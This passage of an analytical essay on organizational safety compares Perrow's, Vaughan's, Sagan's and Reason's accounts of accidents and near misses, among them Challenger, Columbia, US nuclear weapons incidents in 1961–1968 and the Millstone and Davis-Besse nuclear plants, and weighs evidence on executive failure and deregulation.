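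Some of Vaughan's other evidence can also be read as showing either culture or power. One engineer regretted not having done everything he could to stop the launch, but explained, "I'm not of that grade structure." Vaughan quotes this as an example of the engineering profession's respect for hierarchy, but it could equally show that he knew he could not overrule his superiors. The manager of the booster project told her that he had spent more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. This may well have been an unexamined habit, but it still meant attending to NASA's costs before the risks to the crew.

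When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her.

### Columbia, 2003

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and hit the left wing. Foam had been damaging shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan joined the staff of the investigating board and wrote the chapter of its report that compared the two accidents.

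The Columbia board gave organizational causes as much weight as the foam, and described a "broken safety culture". It also found causes at higher levels of government than the 1986 Commission had. In *System Effects*, Vaughan quotes its finding that past decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had "set the Columbia accident in motion" by straining the program's resources and schedule.

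She also describes what happened to the reforms made after Challenger. The Commission had asked for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The office NASA created lacked this authority, and the safety staff at each center still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Budgets rose at first and then fell, and NASA cut its safety staff again. Meanwhile, the shuttle had to meet a new schedule for the International Space Station.

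After Columbia, NASA advertised for a contractor to change its culture and gave bidders three weeks over Christmas and New Year, later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. The winning company surveyed the staff, 40 percent of whom replied, and began training managers to listen. It also encouraged engineers to speak up, although Boisjoly had already done so before the Challenger launch. Vaughan objected that the program left goals, schedule pressure and the distribution of power unchanged.

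Perrow's 1999 objection helps to explain this history. If a culture reflects what the people in charge want, it won't change for long while they want something else, in this case more flights than the budget could safely support. But Columbia is a less straightforward case of overruling. Vaughan points out that, unlike with the O-rings, there was no trail of worried memos about foam before the accident. The board did find that hierarchy silenced engineers' concerns after the foam had hit the wing.

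### "Safety culture" as an explanation

Other sociologists have made the same complaint as Perrow about the idea of safety culture in general. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) found that references to safety culture more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and sorted them by what people meant by culture. Some treated it as attitudes that cause behavior, and others as something managers can design. Silbey thinks neither explains accidents well. She sees culture as emerging from what people do together, including their conflicts, and not as something anyone can simply install. She argues that talk of safety culture hides differences of interest and power, and often puts responsibility on the workers with the least authority. It also makes dangerous systems seem manageable, so people stop discussing whether to give them up.

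Reason asked in 1997 how to "engineer" a safety culture, which places him among those who think managers can design one. Silbey's point about interests applies to him, but her point about low-level workers applies less well, because he looked for remedies in the conditions under which people work rather than in their attitudes.

The Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen made a related criticism in his 2009 article "Safety Culture and the Issue of Power". Henriqson and colleagues, in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, cite him as observing that a "good safety culture" often presupposes that everyone agrees about values and risks. There was no such agreement at Thiokol. An account that begins from shared beliefs can explain why the engineers had accepted the joint for years, but it explains little about whose view wins once they stop accepting it.

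Blaming the culture can also cause practical problems. Norway's petroleum rules have required companies to have a good health, safety and environment culture since 2001. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that naming "culture" as a cause may lead investigators in that industry to stop looking too early, and that blaming rule-breaking on a poor culture may have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing the rules.

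### Vaughan's reply, and what could settle the matter

Vaughan can fairly answer that she never left power out. In her account, the White House and Congress slashed NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and made efficiency the measure of success. NASA's leaders then sped up the launch schedule to keep their funding, and engineers and managers learned to see the resulting compromises as normal. She criticizes the 1986 Commission for treating schedule pressure as NASA's own doing and for blaming middle managers, whom NASA then transferred or allowed to retire early. Here she traces the causes higher up than Perrow does when he writes about the teleconference. Her account also supports his claim that power determines who takes the blame, since a commission appointed by the president did not count the White House's budget decisions among the causes. Vaughan doesn't suspect a cover-up,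 though. She thinks the members tried hard, and attributes their errors to hindsight and a three-month deadline.

Both accept that powerful people created the pressure. They disagree about whether the managers who gave in to it believed the launch was safe enough or put a customer's wishes ahead of a danger they recognized.

Thiokol's internal papers would be the best evidence for deciding between Perrow's and Vaughan's readings. Meiksins notes that Vaughan had limited access to events there, and that concern about the O-rings may have been greater than it appeared. The Commission mentions growing frustration in 1985 among the Thiokol engineers testing the joint. Perrow's reading would be much stronger if the papers showed that managers privately shared that concern while certifying the boosters as ready, or that they weighed the contract during the caucus. If their private notes were as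 confident as their charts, that would greatly strengthen Vaughan's reading instead.

Earlier launches offer another test. The two-month delay shows that the booster engineers could sometimes get their way. It would help to know how good their data was then and how much the delay cost NASA. If managers accepted thin evidence when the schedule was loose but rejected it when the schedule was tight, production pressure determined what counted as proof. If they always required the same kind of evidence, Vaughan is right that the engineers lost under the usual rules.

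Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those before many other flights, while Lund and Boisjoly testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Perrow's case about that night depends heavily on Lund and Boisjoly's account, and records of earlier reviews could show who was right. Even if they were right, Challenger would be an executive failure in Perrow's sense only if the managers also knew that they were taking a dangerous course. Lund's testimony suggests that he had talked himself out of believing this.

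## Near misses with US nuclear weapons: conflicting interests without profit

Thiokol had a large contract to protect, which complicates the Challenger case. The American officers who handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War had no customers or shareholders, and an accidental war would probably have killed them too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, searched the records of the US nuclear forces and found many more near misses than anyone had recognized. He argued that conflicting interests within the military had kept it from learning much from them.

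### High reliability theory

Sagan was testing a theory more hopeful than Perrow's. In the mid-1980s, the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts noticed that some organizations doing dangerous work had far better records than expected. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1998), they accepted that most studies expected such organizations to fail spectacularly at some point, and that experience seemed to support this. They wanted to know how the exceptions avoided such failures.

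*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the exceptions the researchers chose: American air traffic control, the electricity operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and, later, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers watched ordinary working days at these sites and interviewed the staff, whereas Perrow had mostly worked from documents written after accidents.

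High reliability theory, which grew out of these studies, attributes a good safety record to an organization's design and management. *High reliability organizations* lists the theory's main features, following Sagan's summary. Leaders consistently put safety first and say so, and they let the people closest to a danger act without waiting for orders. Staff train constantly, rehearse imagined failures and learn from small mishaps as well as large ones. The organization also keeps backups, so a second device or person can catch what the first one misses.

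The case for backups is partly arithmetic. If a warning line fails one time in a hundred, two lines that fail independently will both be down only one time in ten thousand. Unreliable parts can therefore form a very reliable system, as long as nothing can disable them all at once.

Sagan did not think the theory naive. He said its supporters believed that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

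### A test the theory ought to pass

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) chose to study US nuclear forces because high reliability theory should do well there. Commanders had money for backup systems and could discipline their people far more strictly than a company can. Nobody wanted an accidental nuclear war, and no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

Sagan later debated the spread of nuclear weapons with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who expected new nuclear states to look after their arsenals because they had "every incentive" to do so. Sagan replies in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that Waltz treats a state as one careful person. The people who handle the weapons belong to particular units and services, whose interests can differ from the country's. They also work with a tightly coupled system, since a force that must strike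 back promptly under attack has little time to check a warning.

### The bomber over Thule

In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union developed missiles that could reach the United States. The Americans built a chain of warning radars, one of them at Thule in Greenland. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, planned to get its bombers into the air as soon as a warning came. But if the line from Thule went dead, SAC would not know whether the equipment had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base.

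The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which was responsible for warning of an attack, put sensors at Thule to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted its own check, and kept a B-52 bomber circling over the base to see whether the base was still there. The bomber carried nuclear bombs because it belonged to a force that SAC kept permanently in the air, ready for war.

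A good argument for the flights was that a crew could check whether Thule had been attacked if communications failed. On 24 November 1961, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC's headquarters lost all its links to NORAD and to the three early-warning radar sites. The lines were backups for one another, but they all ran through the same relay station. A B-52 near Thule confirmed that nobody had attacked the base.

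In January 1968 a B-52 on the Thule mission crashed near the base. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* recounts that it was carrying four nuclear bombs and that the crash contaminated the surrounding area. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, the sensors, which were meant to prevent a false alarm, could have reported it just as the bomber fell silent, giving SAC what looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack. Sagan writes that nobody at SAC headquarters or the Pentagon had imagined this.

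The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. But SAC still planned to send B-52s with nuclear weapons over Thule in future crises. It had not accepted that the monitoring flight was itself a danger.

Sagan says that SAC wanted to control its own means of warning, which helps explain why it added an aircraft to a base that already had NORAD's sensors. But the 1961 failure also gave SAC an honest reason to want another check, and SAC's failure to foresee the crash looks like what Reason calls a fallible decision. Thule supports the claim that backups can make a system more complex and dangerous better than the claim that anyone put a unit's interests ahead of safety. Supporters of high reliability theory could also point out that the bombs did not detonate.

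### October 1962

The incident that best supports Sagan's argument about interests happened during the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana tampered with their new Minuteman missiles to be able to launch them immediately on their own, a serious violation of the safety rules. The Air Force investigated after the crisis, but somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Some thirty years later, Sagan described the incident at a conference shortly before his book appeared, and Connor reported it in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*.

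The officers may well have thought they were doing their duty, since a missile that cannot be fired is useless in a war. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that the debate between Perrow's followers and the Berkeley group confuses reliability with safety. At Malmstrom, for example, the officers had made their missiles more reliable as weapons but much less safe. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for altering the evidence.

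Sagan describes two other incidents from the same month that had little to do with anyone's interests. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack.

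On 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They rechecked their data and confirmed the report. A colleague had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains that a satellite happened to rise over the horizon at the same time. NORAD realized its mistake when no explosion came.

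According to Sagan, the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these three incidents, because higher authorities either never heard about the danger or failed to recognize it. US commands repeated many of the same risky operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973.

### Sagan's political theory

Sagan made a more general argument in his 1994 paper "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability". Perrow's 1984 theory concerned complexity and coupling. Sagan added group interests, the separate aims of units, professions and leaders inside an organization, which can conflict with safety. Missile crews have different aims than their commanders, and people at a base have different aims than those at headquarters. Some senior people may put safety first while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own careers.

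People close to a mishap often have good reason to keep quiet, because they may lose their jobs if they report it. Their leaders have a reason to blame them. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* argues that finding an operator at fault clears the people above, and that firing the operator is usually cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators who know this report less, so leaders learn less about what is going wrong. Even a leader who sincerely asks for reports may not get them, because staff remember that the last person to make one was punished.

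If an accident is too big to hide, the most powerful people often decide what lesson to draw. In a passage that Dekker and Nyce quote, Sagan says this is why so many accidents "get blamed on the most proximate cause", usually an operator's error, rather than on faulty design or bad management. Perrow had said much the same about investigations by interested parties. Sagan adds that blaming the operators teaches them to hide the next mishap.

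Group interests can also undermine the other remedies of high reliability theory. After an accident, leaders may add backups mainly to show that they are doing something, and a unit may welcome a backup because it brings more staff and money. A strong culture can make people dismiss outsiders and protect the organization's reputation, if necessary by covering things up. The discipline meant to keep nuclear weapons safe may therefore help to hide safety failures.

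The 1962 incidents support some steps of this argument better than others. At Malmstrom, people withheld information from their superiors. The incident does not show leaders blaming an operator, because whoever altered the evidence kept them from knowing there was anything to blame anyone for. Dekker and Nyce give a clearer example of such blame, from a company. After two Boeing 737s crashed, Boeing's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The fault turned out to be in the rudder's control units, and crashes of this kind stopped after an expensive repair. But Boeing had money at stake, so its conduct cannot show that leaders also blame operators when there is no profit involved.

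### Interests other than profit

Malmstrom doesn't fit Perrow's picture of people who gain from running a dangerous system unsafely while others bear the harm. The officers made no money from tampering with the missiles, and a war would have endangered them as much as anyone. But they were under something like production pressure. A missile base exists to be able to fire, and in a crisis that ability seems more urgent than the rules.

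Sagan does not report that top commanders knew of the tampering at Malmstrom, so on his account it was not an executive failure either. The officers at the base had less formal authority, but they controlled the missiles and the evidence. Anyone who looks for power only at the top of an organization would miss this.

Group interests can also affect which weapons exist. Sagan argues that the Air Force neglected long-range missiles for years because it was devoted to piloted bombers. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay ranked these missiles sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The program got adequate money only after civilian officials threatened to set up a separate agency to run it. LeMay may have been protecting the bomber force, or he may have believed that bombers were better. His motive cannot be determined from the ranking alone, and Perrow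 and Vaughan had the same difficulty with Thiokol's managers.

Profit is therefore one of several interests that can conflict with safety. A government that took over a dangerous industry would remove the shareholders but would still have rival departments and officials with careers to protect. Profit may matter in a case like Bhopal, but critics who find a profit motive there have to show that it contributed more to the accident than the ordinary interests found in any large organization.

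### The Berkeley group's replies

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published Sagan's article alongside replies from both sides. La Porte titled his "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier, La Porte denied that his group's work competed with Perrow's and described it as a continuation. Perrow rejected the connection in the same issue.

Rochlin, who joined La Porte in a rejoinder to Perrow, had argued in 1993 that the label "high reliability" wrongly suggested that the group had measured these organizations against a fixed standard. The researchers had studied how people manage a demanding technology from day to day. He preferred "reliability-seeking", which describes an organization's aim without implying that it succeeds.

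These are reasonable objections. The group had chosen a few organizations that society demands operate without failure, and had never counted NASA among them. It also did not set out to advise managers. If the researchers claimed only that some organizations do unusually well, Sagan's near misses don't refute them.

The group studied only successful organizations, so it could not show which of their features made them succeed. Organizations that failed may have had the same features. Perrow had found a similar gap in accident investigations. Bourrier's own research partly fills this gap. She compared four nuclear plants and found that workers at some of them often made informal adjustments to the rules, while workers at others seldom did. She traced the difference to how each plant organized its work. This is good evidence that management matters, though it cannot show that good management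 is enough.

Perrow also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or becoming too close to the people they studied to judge them. The concern is fair, since researchers who depend on an organization for access may hesitate to criticize it. But the documents Sagan relied on have a similar weakness. The Malmstrom investigation shows that a military file may be incomplete because an officer wanted it to be.

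The argument was still going on in 2009, when Perrow commented on an attempt to reconcile the two theories. According to a reply by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, he repeated that high reliability practices cannot prevent normal accidents and suggested that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some other accidents.

### Making conflicts visible, and handing power down

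In the 1994 article, Sagan proposed making conflicts of interest more visible. He called for "constant awareness that politics pervades organizations that manage hazardous technologies", a phrase Dekker and Nyce quote. Such awareness might lead an investigator to distrust a convenient report, but restoring the evidence from Malmstrom would have required someone outside the unit to inspect the missiles.

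Sagan goes further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He wants the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store the warheads away from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilian organizations in charge of the warheads, so that an officer who tampered with a missile would have no warhead to launch. He is less optimistic about other countries, where he expects efforts to strengthen civilian control of the military to work best where they are least needed. He also warns that help with weapons safety could backfire if it persuaded a new nuclear state that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert.

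Dekker and Nyce find that when safety researchers address power, they usually propose giving more of it to people lower in the hierarchy. Airlines train crew members to speak up, and some hospitals encourage junior staff to question the surgeon. But junior surgeons still need letters of recommendation from senior surgeons, so they have a good reason to stay silent despite the training. Dekker and Nyce also discuss an analysis of the shuttle accidents that began with NASA's organizational faults but ended by recommending that engineers be more responsible, and even that those who failed to prevent harm could lose their licenses.

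They make a similar criticism of "just culture", a policy many hospitals have adopted to separate honest mistakes from reckless ones. Managers decide which is which, and in surveys, doctors have rated the results as fairer than nurses have.

Dekker and Nyce want researchers to stop treating power as something that people at the top own. Nurses, they point out, have some power because they can make a patient's symptoms sound more urgent or threaten to report a doctor. This view helps explain Malmstrom, where officers at a single base withheld information from their superiors, but it helps less in deciding who should have acted. Officers on the base could have left the missiles alone, but only people much higher up could have taken the bombs off the Thule flights.

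## Millstone nuclear plant, 1986–1999: executive failure

To show that executives sometimes knowingly choose danger, Perrow needed a record of what they knew, which Bhopal, Challenger and Malmstrom had not given him. He thought he had found one at Millstone, a three-reactor plant on the Connecticut coast owned by Northeast Utilities. In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow (2007) argues that the company's executives spent a decade cutting costs despite warnings from their own staff and the government. Millstone never had a major accident, but the case is important because of the company's papers.

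Perrow took most of his evidence from *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2004), by the economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal. They had testified for ten small utilities that were suing Northeast, which gave them access to documents that researchers rarely see. Although they testified for one side, the documents were Northeast's own.

### Cutting costs before the competition arrived

Until the mid-1980s the Millstone reactors had good safety records and few unplanned shutdowns. Northeast was very profitable and had no competitors in its region. Federal deregulation threatened this by requiring utilities to buy surplus electricity from factories that generated their own, and to let rivals use their transmission lines to reach customers. Most of the industry thought serious competition was far off, but Northeast's executives expected it by 1990 and hired the consulting firm McKinsey.

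In 1986 Northeast's executives decided to become the cheapest supplier in New England. The reactors cost much more to run than the company's oil and coal plants, so they were the obvious place to save. Northeast cut maintenance and staff, whereas some other nuclear operators had lowered their costs by running their plants more efficiently. According to Perrow, it was soon saving nearly $70 million a year at its nuclear plants, and it cut 1,100 jobs. Profits rose every year after 1989, although the expected competition had still not arrived.

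The executives heard early on about the effects of the cuts. An internal memo from about 1990 listed excessive overtime, the loss of qualified people, and failure to carry out required inspections or write adequate safety reports. In 1990 and 1991 the reactors had long unplanned shutdowns, some caused by corrosion in pipes that nobody had maintained, and in 1991 they ran less than half the time. A company task force urged that engineers aim for "excellence in performance and not cost containment".

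A shutdown is expensive because the company must repair the reactor and get electricity elsewhere. Economists often argue that this expense gives owners enough reason to maintain their plants. Northeast's accounting weakened that incentive because the company could charge shutdown costs against future revenue, which kept current profits looking healthy. Perrow blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, for allowing this. The charge is odd because state commissions, not the NRC, decided which costs a utility could recover from its customers.

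In May 1993 the NRC rebuked Northeast for harassing a supervisor who had raised safety concerns. The company paid a $100,000 fine, about one seven-hundredth of what it was saving each year at the reactors. Its operating earnings rose 15 percent that year.

The same summer, a vital valve at Millstone began to leak. A proper repair would have required closing the reactor for two weeks. Workers instead drilled into the valve, injected sealant, and closed the hole with a pneumatic hammer. The hole kept opening, and they hammered it some thirty times until a stud supporting the valve broke and the reactor lost pressure and had to shut down anyway. The NRC concluded that the repair had risked a loss of coolant, which had caused the core at Three Mile Island to melt. A contract inspector had seen a significant safety risk in the work but approved it "to prevent a confrontation with management".

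In 1994 the pay packages of the two top executives rose by 37 percent. The next year the NRC's executive director and the industry's peer-review institute, in separate meetings, went through the plant's problems in detail with the company's trustees (its board members). The trustees thanked the NRC's officials and promised to do better. A year later they approved a more ambitious plan to cut costs by 40 percent over five years.

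### Hot fuel and a shutdown

The public learned about Millstone's refueling practices from a *Time* magazine cover story in March 1996. Used fuel rods come out of a reactor hot and intensely radioactive, and have to cool in a pool of water. The rules required Millstone to wait before unloading them and then to move only a third of the core at a time. The plant was moving the whole core at once, and so soon that the heat sometimes melted workers' shoes.

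George Galatis, an engineer there, realized that this violated the plant's license. He pressed management about it for eighteen months without success, then went to the NRC and learned that it already knew. The agency's inspector general later found that the inspectors stationed at Millstone had watched the unloading but did not know the license well enough to see that it was illegal. Nobody had calculated whether the pool's cooling system had enough capacity.

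Perrow presents this as part of the cost cutting, but *Time* reported that the practice had gone on for twenty years, so it began about a decade before the executives adopted their strategy. The strategy may explain why they would not listen to Galatis, but not why the plant started unloading fuel that way.

By this time the reactors were failing one after another, and during 1996 all three were out of service. The NRC would not let them restart until the company had reorganized and refitted the plant. Connecticut's utility regulators then ruled that Northeast had mismanaged the reactors and could not charge its customers for the shutdowns. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Detroit Edison* records that the NRC also proposed fines of $2.1 million, the most it had ever sought. The NRC imposed no separate fine for the fuel unloading, explaining that this was partly because those violations were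 more than five years old and the time limit had passed.

In September 1999 two Northeast subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felonies, and the company agreed to pay a record $10 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* reports that the company had faked the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operator licenses, and that six of the convictions were for polluting Long Island Sound. The US attorney accused the company of choosing "profits over the public". None of the felonies was for neglecting maintenance, and the defendants were companies, not executives.

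Perrow writes that Northeast then declared bankruptcy, but this appears to be a mistake. The New York utility Consolidated Edison agreed in 1999 to merge with Northeast, then went to court in 2001 to escape the deal. Its main worry, Nuclear Engineering International reported, was that Northeast *could* get into the kind of trouble that had nearly bankrupted two Californian utilities. In 2002 Millstone's new owner, Dominion, announced that Northeast would reimburse it for an old NRC fine, and the announcement gave Northeast's New York Stock Exchange symbol (Dominion 2002). Perrow may have confused the company with the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, which Northeast had bought and which he elsewhere calls bankrupt. He also overstates how far the scandal forced Northeast to sell its reactors, since Connecticut's deregulation law required the sale anyway.

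The shareholders lost money, and some sued the trustees and officers. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997) reports a $25 million settlement, which the defendants' insurers were to pay to the company. The two top executives, Bernard Fox and R. W. Busch, left with $1.6 million and $3.0 million respectively.

### A test for executive failure

Perrow's definition of executive failure changes over the course of *The Next Catastrophe*. In the introduction, it means that a chief executive ignores staff warnings and forces people to work unsafely. In the Millstone chapter, it means that top management and the board knowingly take risks "in violation of regulatory laws". In the last chapter, it means that top executives make "deliberate, knowing choices that do harm" to the organization, its customers or its environment.

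Which decisions count as executive failure depends on how the term is defined. If executives must break the law, then dangerous but legal decisions never count, and the cuts of 1986 were presumably legal. If they must do harm, then a gamble that happens to cause no harm may not count either. In every version, people at the top chose a dangerous course after someone had warned them about it. To decide whether that happened, one has to ask who made the decision, what warnings reached them, what they knew, whether anyone broke the law, and who gained. Lawbreaking and private gain are useful evidence, but neither seems essential, because an executive could knowingly endanger a town without breaking the law or receiving a bonus.

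Millstone meets most of the criteria for executive failure. The executives chose the strategy, and the trustees backed it. Warnings came from staff, task forces and, in person, the NRC. The executives benefited, and MacAvoy and Rosenthal conclude in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* that ignoring the risk was in management's interest, especially between 1992 and 1996.

It is harder to establish what the executives knew. MacAvoy and Rosenthal follow the risk that the NRC would close the plant and ruin the shareholders. An executive could understand that risk and still think the reactors safe and the NRC fussy. Perrow accepts that nobody at Northeast wanted to come near a meltdown, but he infers from the warnings the executives had received that they knew about the danger to the public. The inference is reasonable, since those warnings included missed inspections at a nuclear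 plant, but it doesn't prove what they knew.

Perrow also disagreed with the two economists' view that what went wrong was a failure of strategy. He thought that description too kind, because to him it implied that the executives hadn't understood the consequences. The economists held that management had acted against the interests of investors, who would have given current earnings less priority. Perrow saw no evidence for this and suspected that investors generally like earnings. If he is right, the conflict at Millstone was more between the company and everyone living near it than between managers and owners.

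### "They obeyed"

The NRC and its consultants called Millstone a management failure. They could point to many faults, including bullied employees, false reports, skipped maintenance and poor training. The NRC responded as it would to bad management, with extra inspectors, lists of requirements and fines. Its senior managers also discussed the company at eleven meetings between June 1991 and 1993, but little changed in response to any of these measures.

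Perrow thought the diagnosis was wrong. The managers at Millstone had a budget that did not allow for proper maintenance, and they kept to it. He wrote that management at the lower levels "did not fail; they obeyed." Training in better management would not have helped, because they were already doing what the executives wanted.

Millstone shows the clearest difference so far between Perrow and Reason. Reason's model describes very well how decisions at the top affect equipment in the plant. But he would call the executives' decision *fallible* and expect the company to correct it once its effects came to light. At Northeast the effects came to light repeatedly and the executives asked for deeper cuts, so by 1995 it is difficult to call this an unnoticed error.

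"Obeyed" claims a little too much. The papers show executives ordering savings, whereas Perrow says they ordered subordinates to break the law. An executive who sets an impossible budget doesn't need to give that order, because someone lower down will break the law to save the money. The executives are still just as responsible, but their responsibility is harder to prove.

After the shutdown, the NRC insisted that Millstone change its culture until workers felt able to raise safety concerns. Researchers from MIT studied the plant, and consultants worked on it for two years. Perrow argued that a safety culture can grow only where top management wants or at least tolerates one, and that at Northeast it was "not in the economic interests of top management". He had made a similar objection to Vaughan's account of NASA.

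The restart complicates Perrow's argument but does not refute it. Two of the reactors returned to service after Fox had retired and a new president had taken over the nuclear division. By then a better culture was in the executives' interest, because without one they had no electricity to sell. The improvement was incomplete, however. The NRC (1999) proposed an $88,000 fine because the company had discriminated against two contract employees in 1997, when it was supposed to be improving its culture.

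### Davis-Besse, 2002

Perrow suspected that the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by then owned by FirstEnergy. In 1977, operators there had made the mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island, but without a serious accident.

Cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. During the 1990s the NRC warned plants about leaks around the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel, and a 1998 video showed significant corrosion at Davis-Besse. Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer who joined in 1999, said he tried to clean off the deposits during a shutdown in 2000 but could not finish in one day. When he came back the next day, the scaffolding was gone and management had signed a report that the job was complete.

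In 2001, after alarming corrosion at another plant, the NRC told operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect them by the end of the year or show that they had done so recently. Davis-Besse asked to wait until its next refueling, and the NRC agreed to a compromise that let it run for several more weeks. When workers cleaned the vessel in 2002, they found a hole the size of a pineapple where acid had eaten through seventy pounds of carbon steel. About half an inch of stainless steel, already bulging, was holding in the cooling water. Congress's Government Accountability Office considered it the most serious near miss since Three Mile Island.

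FirstEnergy moved Siemaszko to other work, and later fired him after he refused to sign a report about cracked pump shafts. The company said he had performed poorly. When Perrow was writing, Siemaszko was contesting charges that he had failed to report the corrosion. His account may be true, but he had strong reasons to blame his superiors.

Perrow is inconsistent about this case. He introduces it as one in which top management overrode its engineers, and then admits that he cannot show that top management knew. The five questions bring out how much less there is to go on than at Millstone:

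| | Millstone | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Top executives, with the trustees' backing | Plant management signed off the cleaning; the part played by top executives is unproven |
| What warnings reached them? | Internal memos, task forces, a visit from the NRC's executive director | NRC warnings and the engineer's protest reached the company, but how far up is unclear |
| What did they know? | That inspections and training were suffering, and that the NRC might close the plant | Not established |
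| Did anyone break the law? | Subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felonies | Charges against the engineer and a $28 million fine for the company were pending |
| Who gained? | The executives; the shareholders too, until 1996 | The company put off a costly shutdown; any gain to executives is unknown |

Perrow concluded from the contrast that executive failure is easy to allege but hard to distinguish from a bad strategy or a badly run organization, and that the evidence usually comes out only when executives are "charged in courts". In Northeast's case, a civil suit and state commission hearings, rather than charges against executives, opened the company's files. Because proof depends on somebody suing, executive failure will look rare whether or not it is, and a critic who believes it is common cannot show this and is hard to refute.

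### Did competition make reactors less safe?

Perrow blamed deregulation for much of this. He thought it had started a "race to the bottom" in maintenance, inspection and staffing, though not at every plant. This claim is easier to test than one about motives, because there are records for every reactor in the country.

From 1999 onward, utilities transferred about half of America's reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. The rest stayed under the old system, in which a state commission sets prices to cover the utility's costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, the economist Catherine Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the two groups of reactors over the same years. This method removes the effects of fixed differences between plants and of nationwide trends. It assumes that safety would have changed similarly in both groups without the transfers.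 Before the transfers, the two groups had similar safety records and trends.

A meltdown is too rare to measure, so she used five substitutes. The figures here come from an earlier version of the study, covering 103 reactors, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*:

| Measure | Change after sale | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | –17% | –28% |
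| Fires | –46% | –54% |
| Serious NRC enforcement actions | –35% | –42% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | –25% | Larger fall, but imprecise |
| Average exposure per worker | –18% | Larger fall, but imprecise |

The second column matters because the reactors ran more of the time after the sale, so there was more time in which something could go wrong. The estimates in the first column are imprecise and could be due to chance, but they make it unlikely that unplanned power changes or enforcement actions rose by more than about 6 percent. Hausman also checked whether the new owners were hiding problems. These owners incurred fewer violations for withholding information from the NRC or for punishing workers who raised concerns, although such violations are too rare to prove much.

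Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they regarded as errors in data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. It is therefore doubtful that the sales made reactors safer, but the evidence does not support the fear that they made them more dangerous.

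Her explanation is that reactors are cheap to run once built, so a company selling at market prices loses heavily every day that one stands idle. A utility under the old system could pass some of that loss on to its customers, so it had less reason to avoid shutdowns. This reverses Perrow's argument, and Millstone partly supports it. Despite the talk of competition, Northeast was still a price-regulated utility while it neglected the reactors. It could defer the cost of shutdowns, and it got into serious financial trouble when Connecticut refused to let customers pay.

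Her study cannot rule out another Millstone, because it gives an average, which can hide one reckless company. It also starts too late, since Northeast made its cuts before any reactors had changed hands, and she left out the oldest Millstone reactor because it had closed by 2000. Her explanation treats a company as a single decision maker that wants to avoid losses, much as Waltz treated a state as one careful person. But Northeast's executives were paid well while the losses were building up, and paid again when they left.

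Hausman (2014) acknowledges the limits of her result in a summary for the London School of Economics. The law caps owners' liability for a catastrophe, so they do not pay its full cost, and their own interest will never make them careful enough. An owner about to close a plant may skimp on repairs. The result also depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe reactors, because otherwise an owner can run one and lose nothing until it breaks.

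### Was the regulator captured?

Political scientists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Perrow came close to describing the NRC this way. His best evidence is that the NRC is funded by fees from the utilities and that Congress sets those fees.

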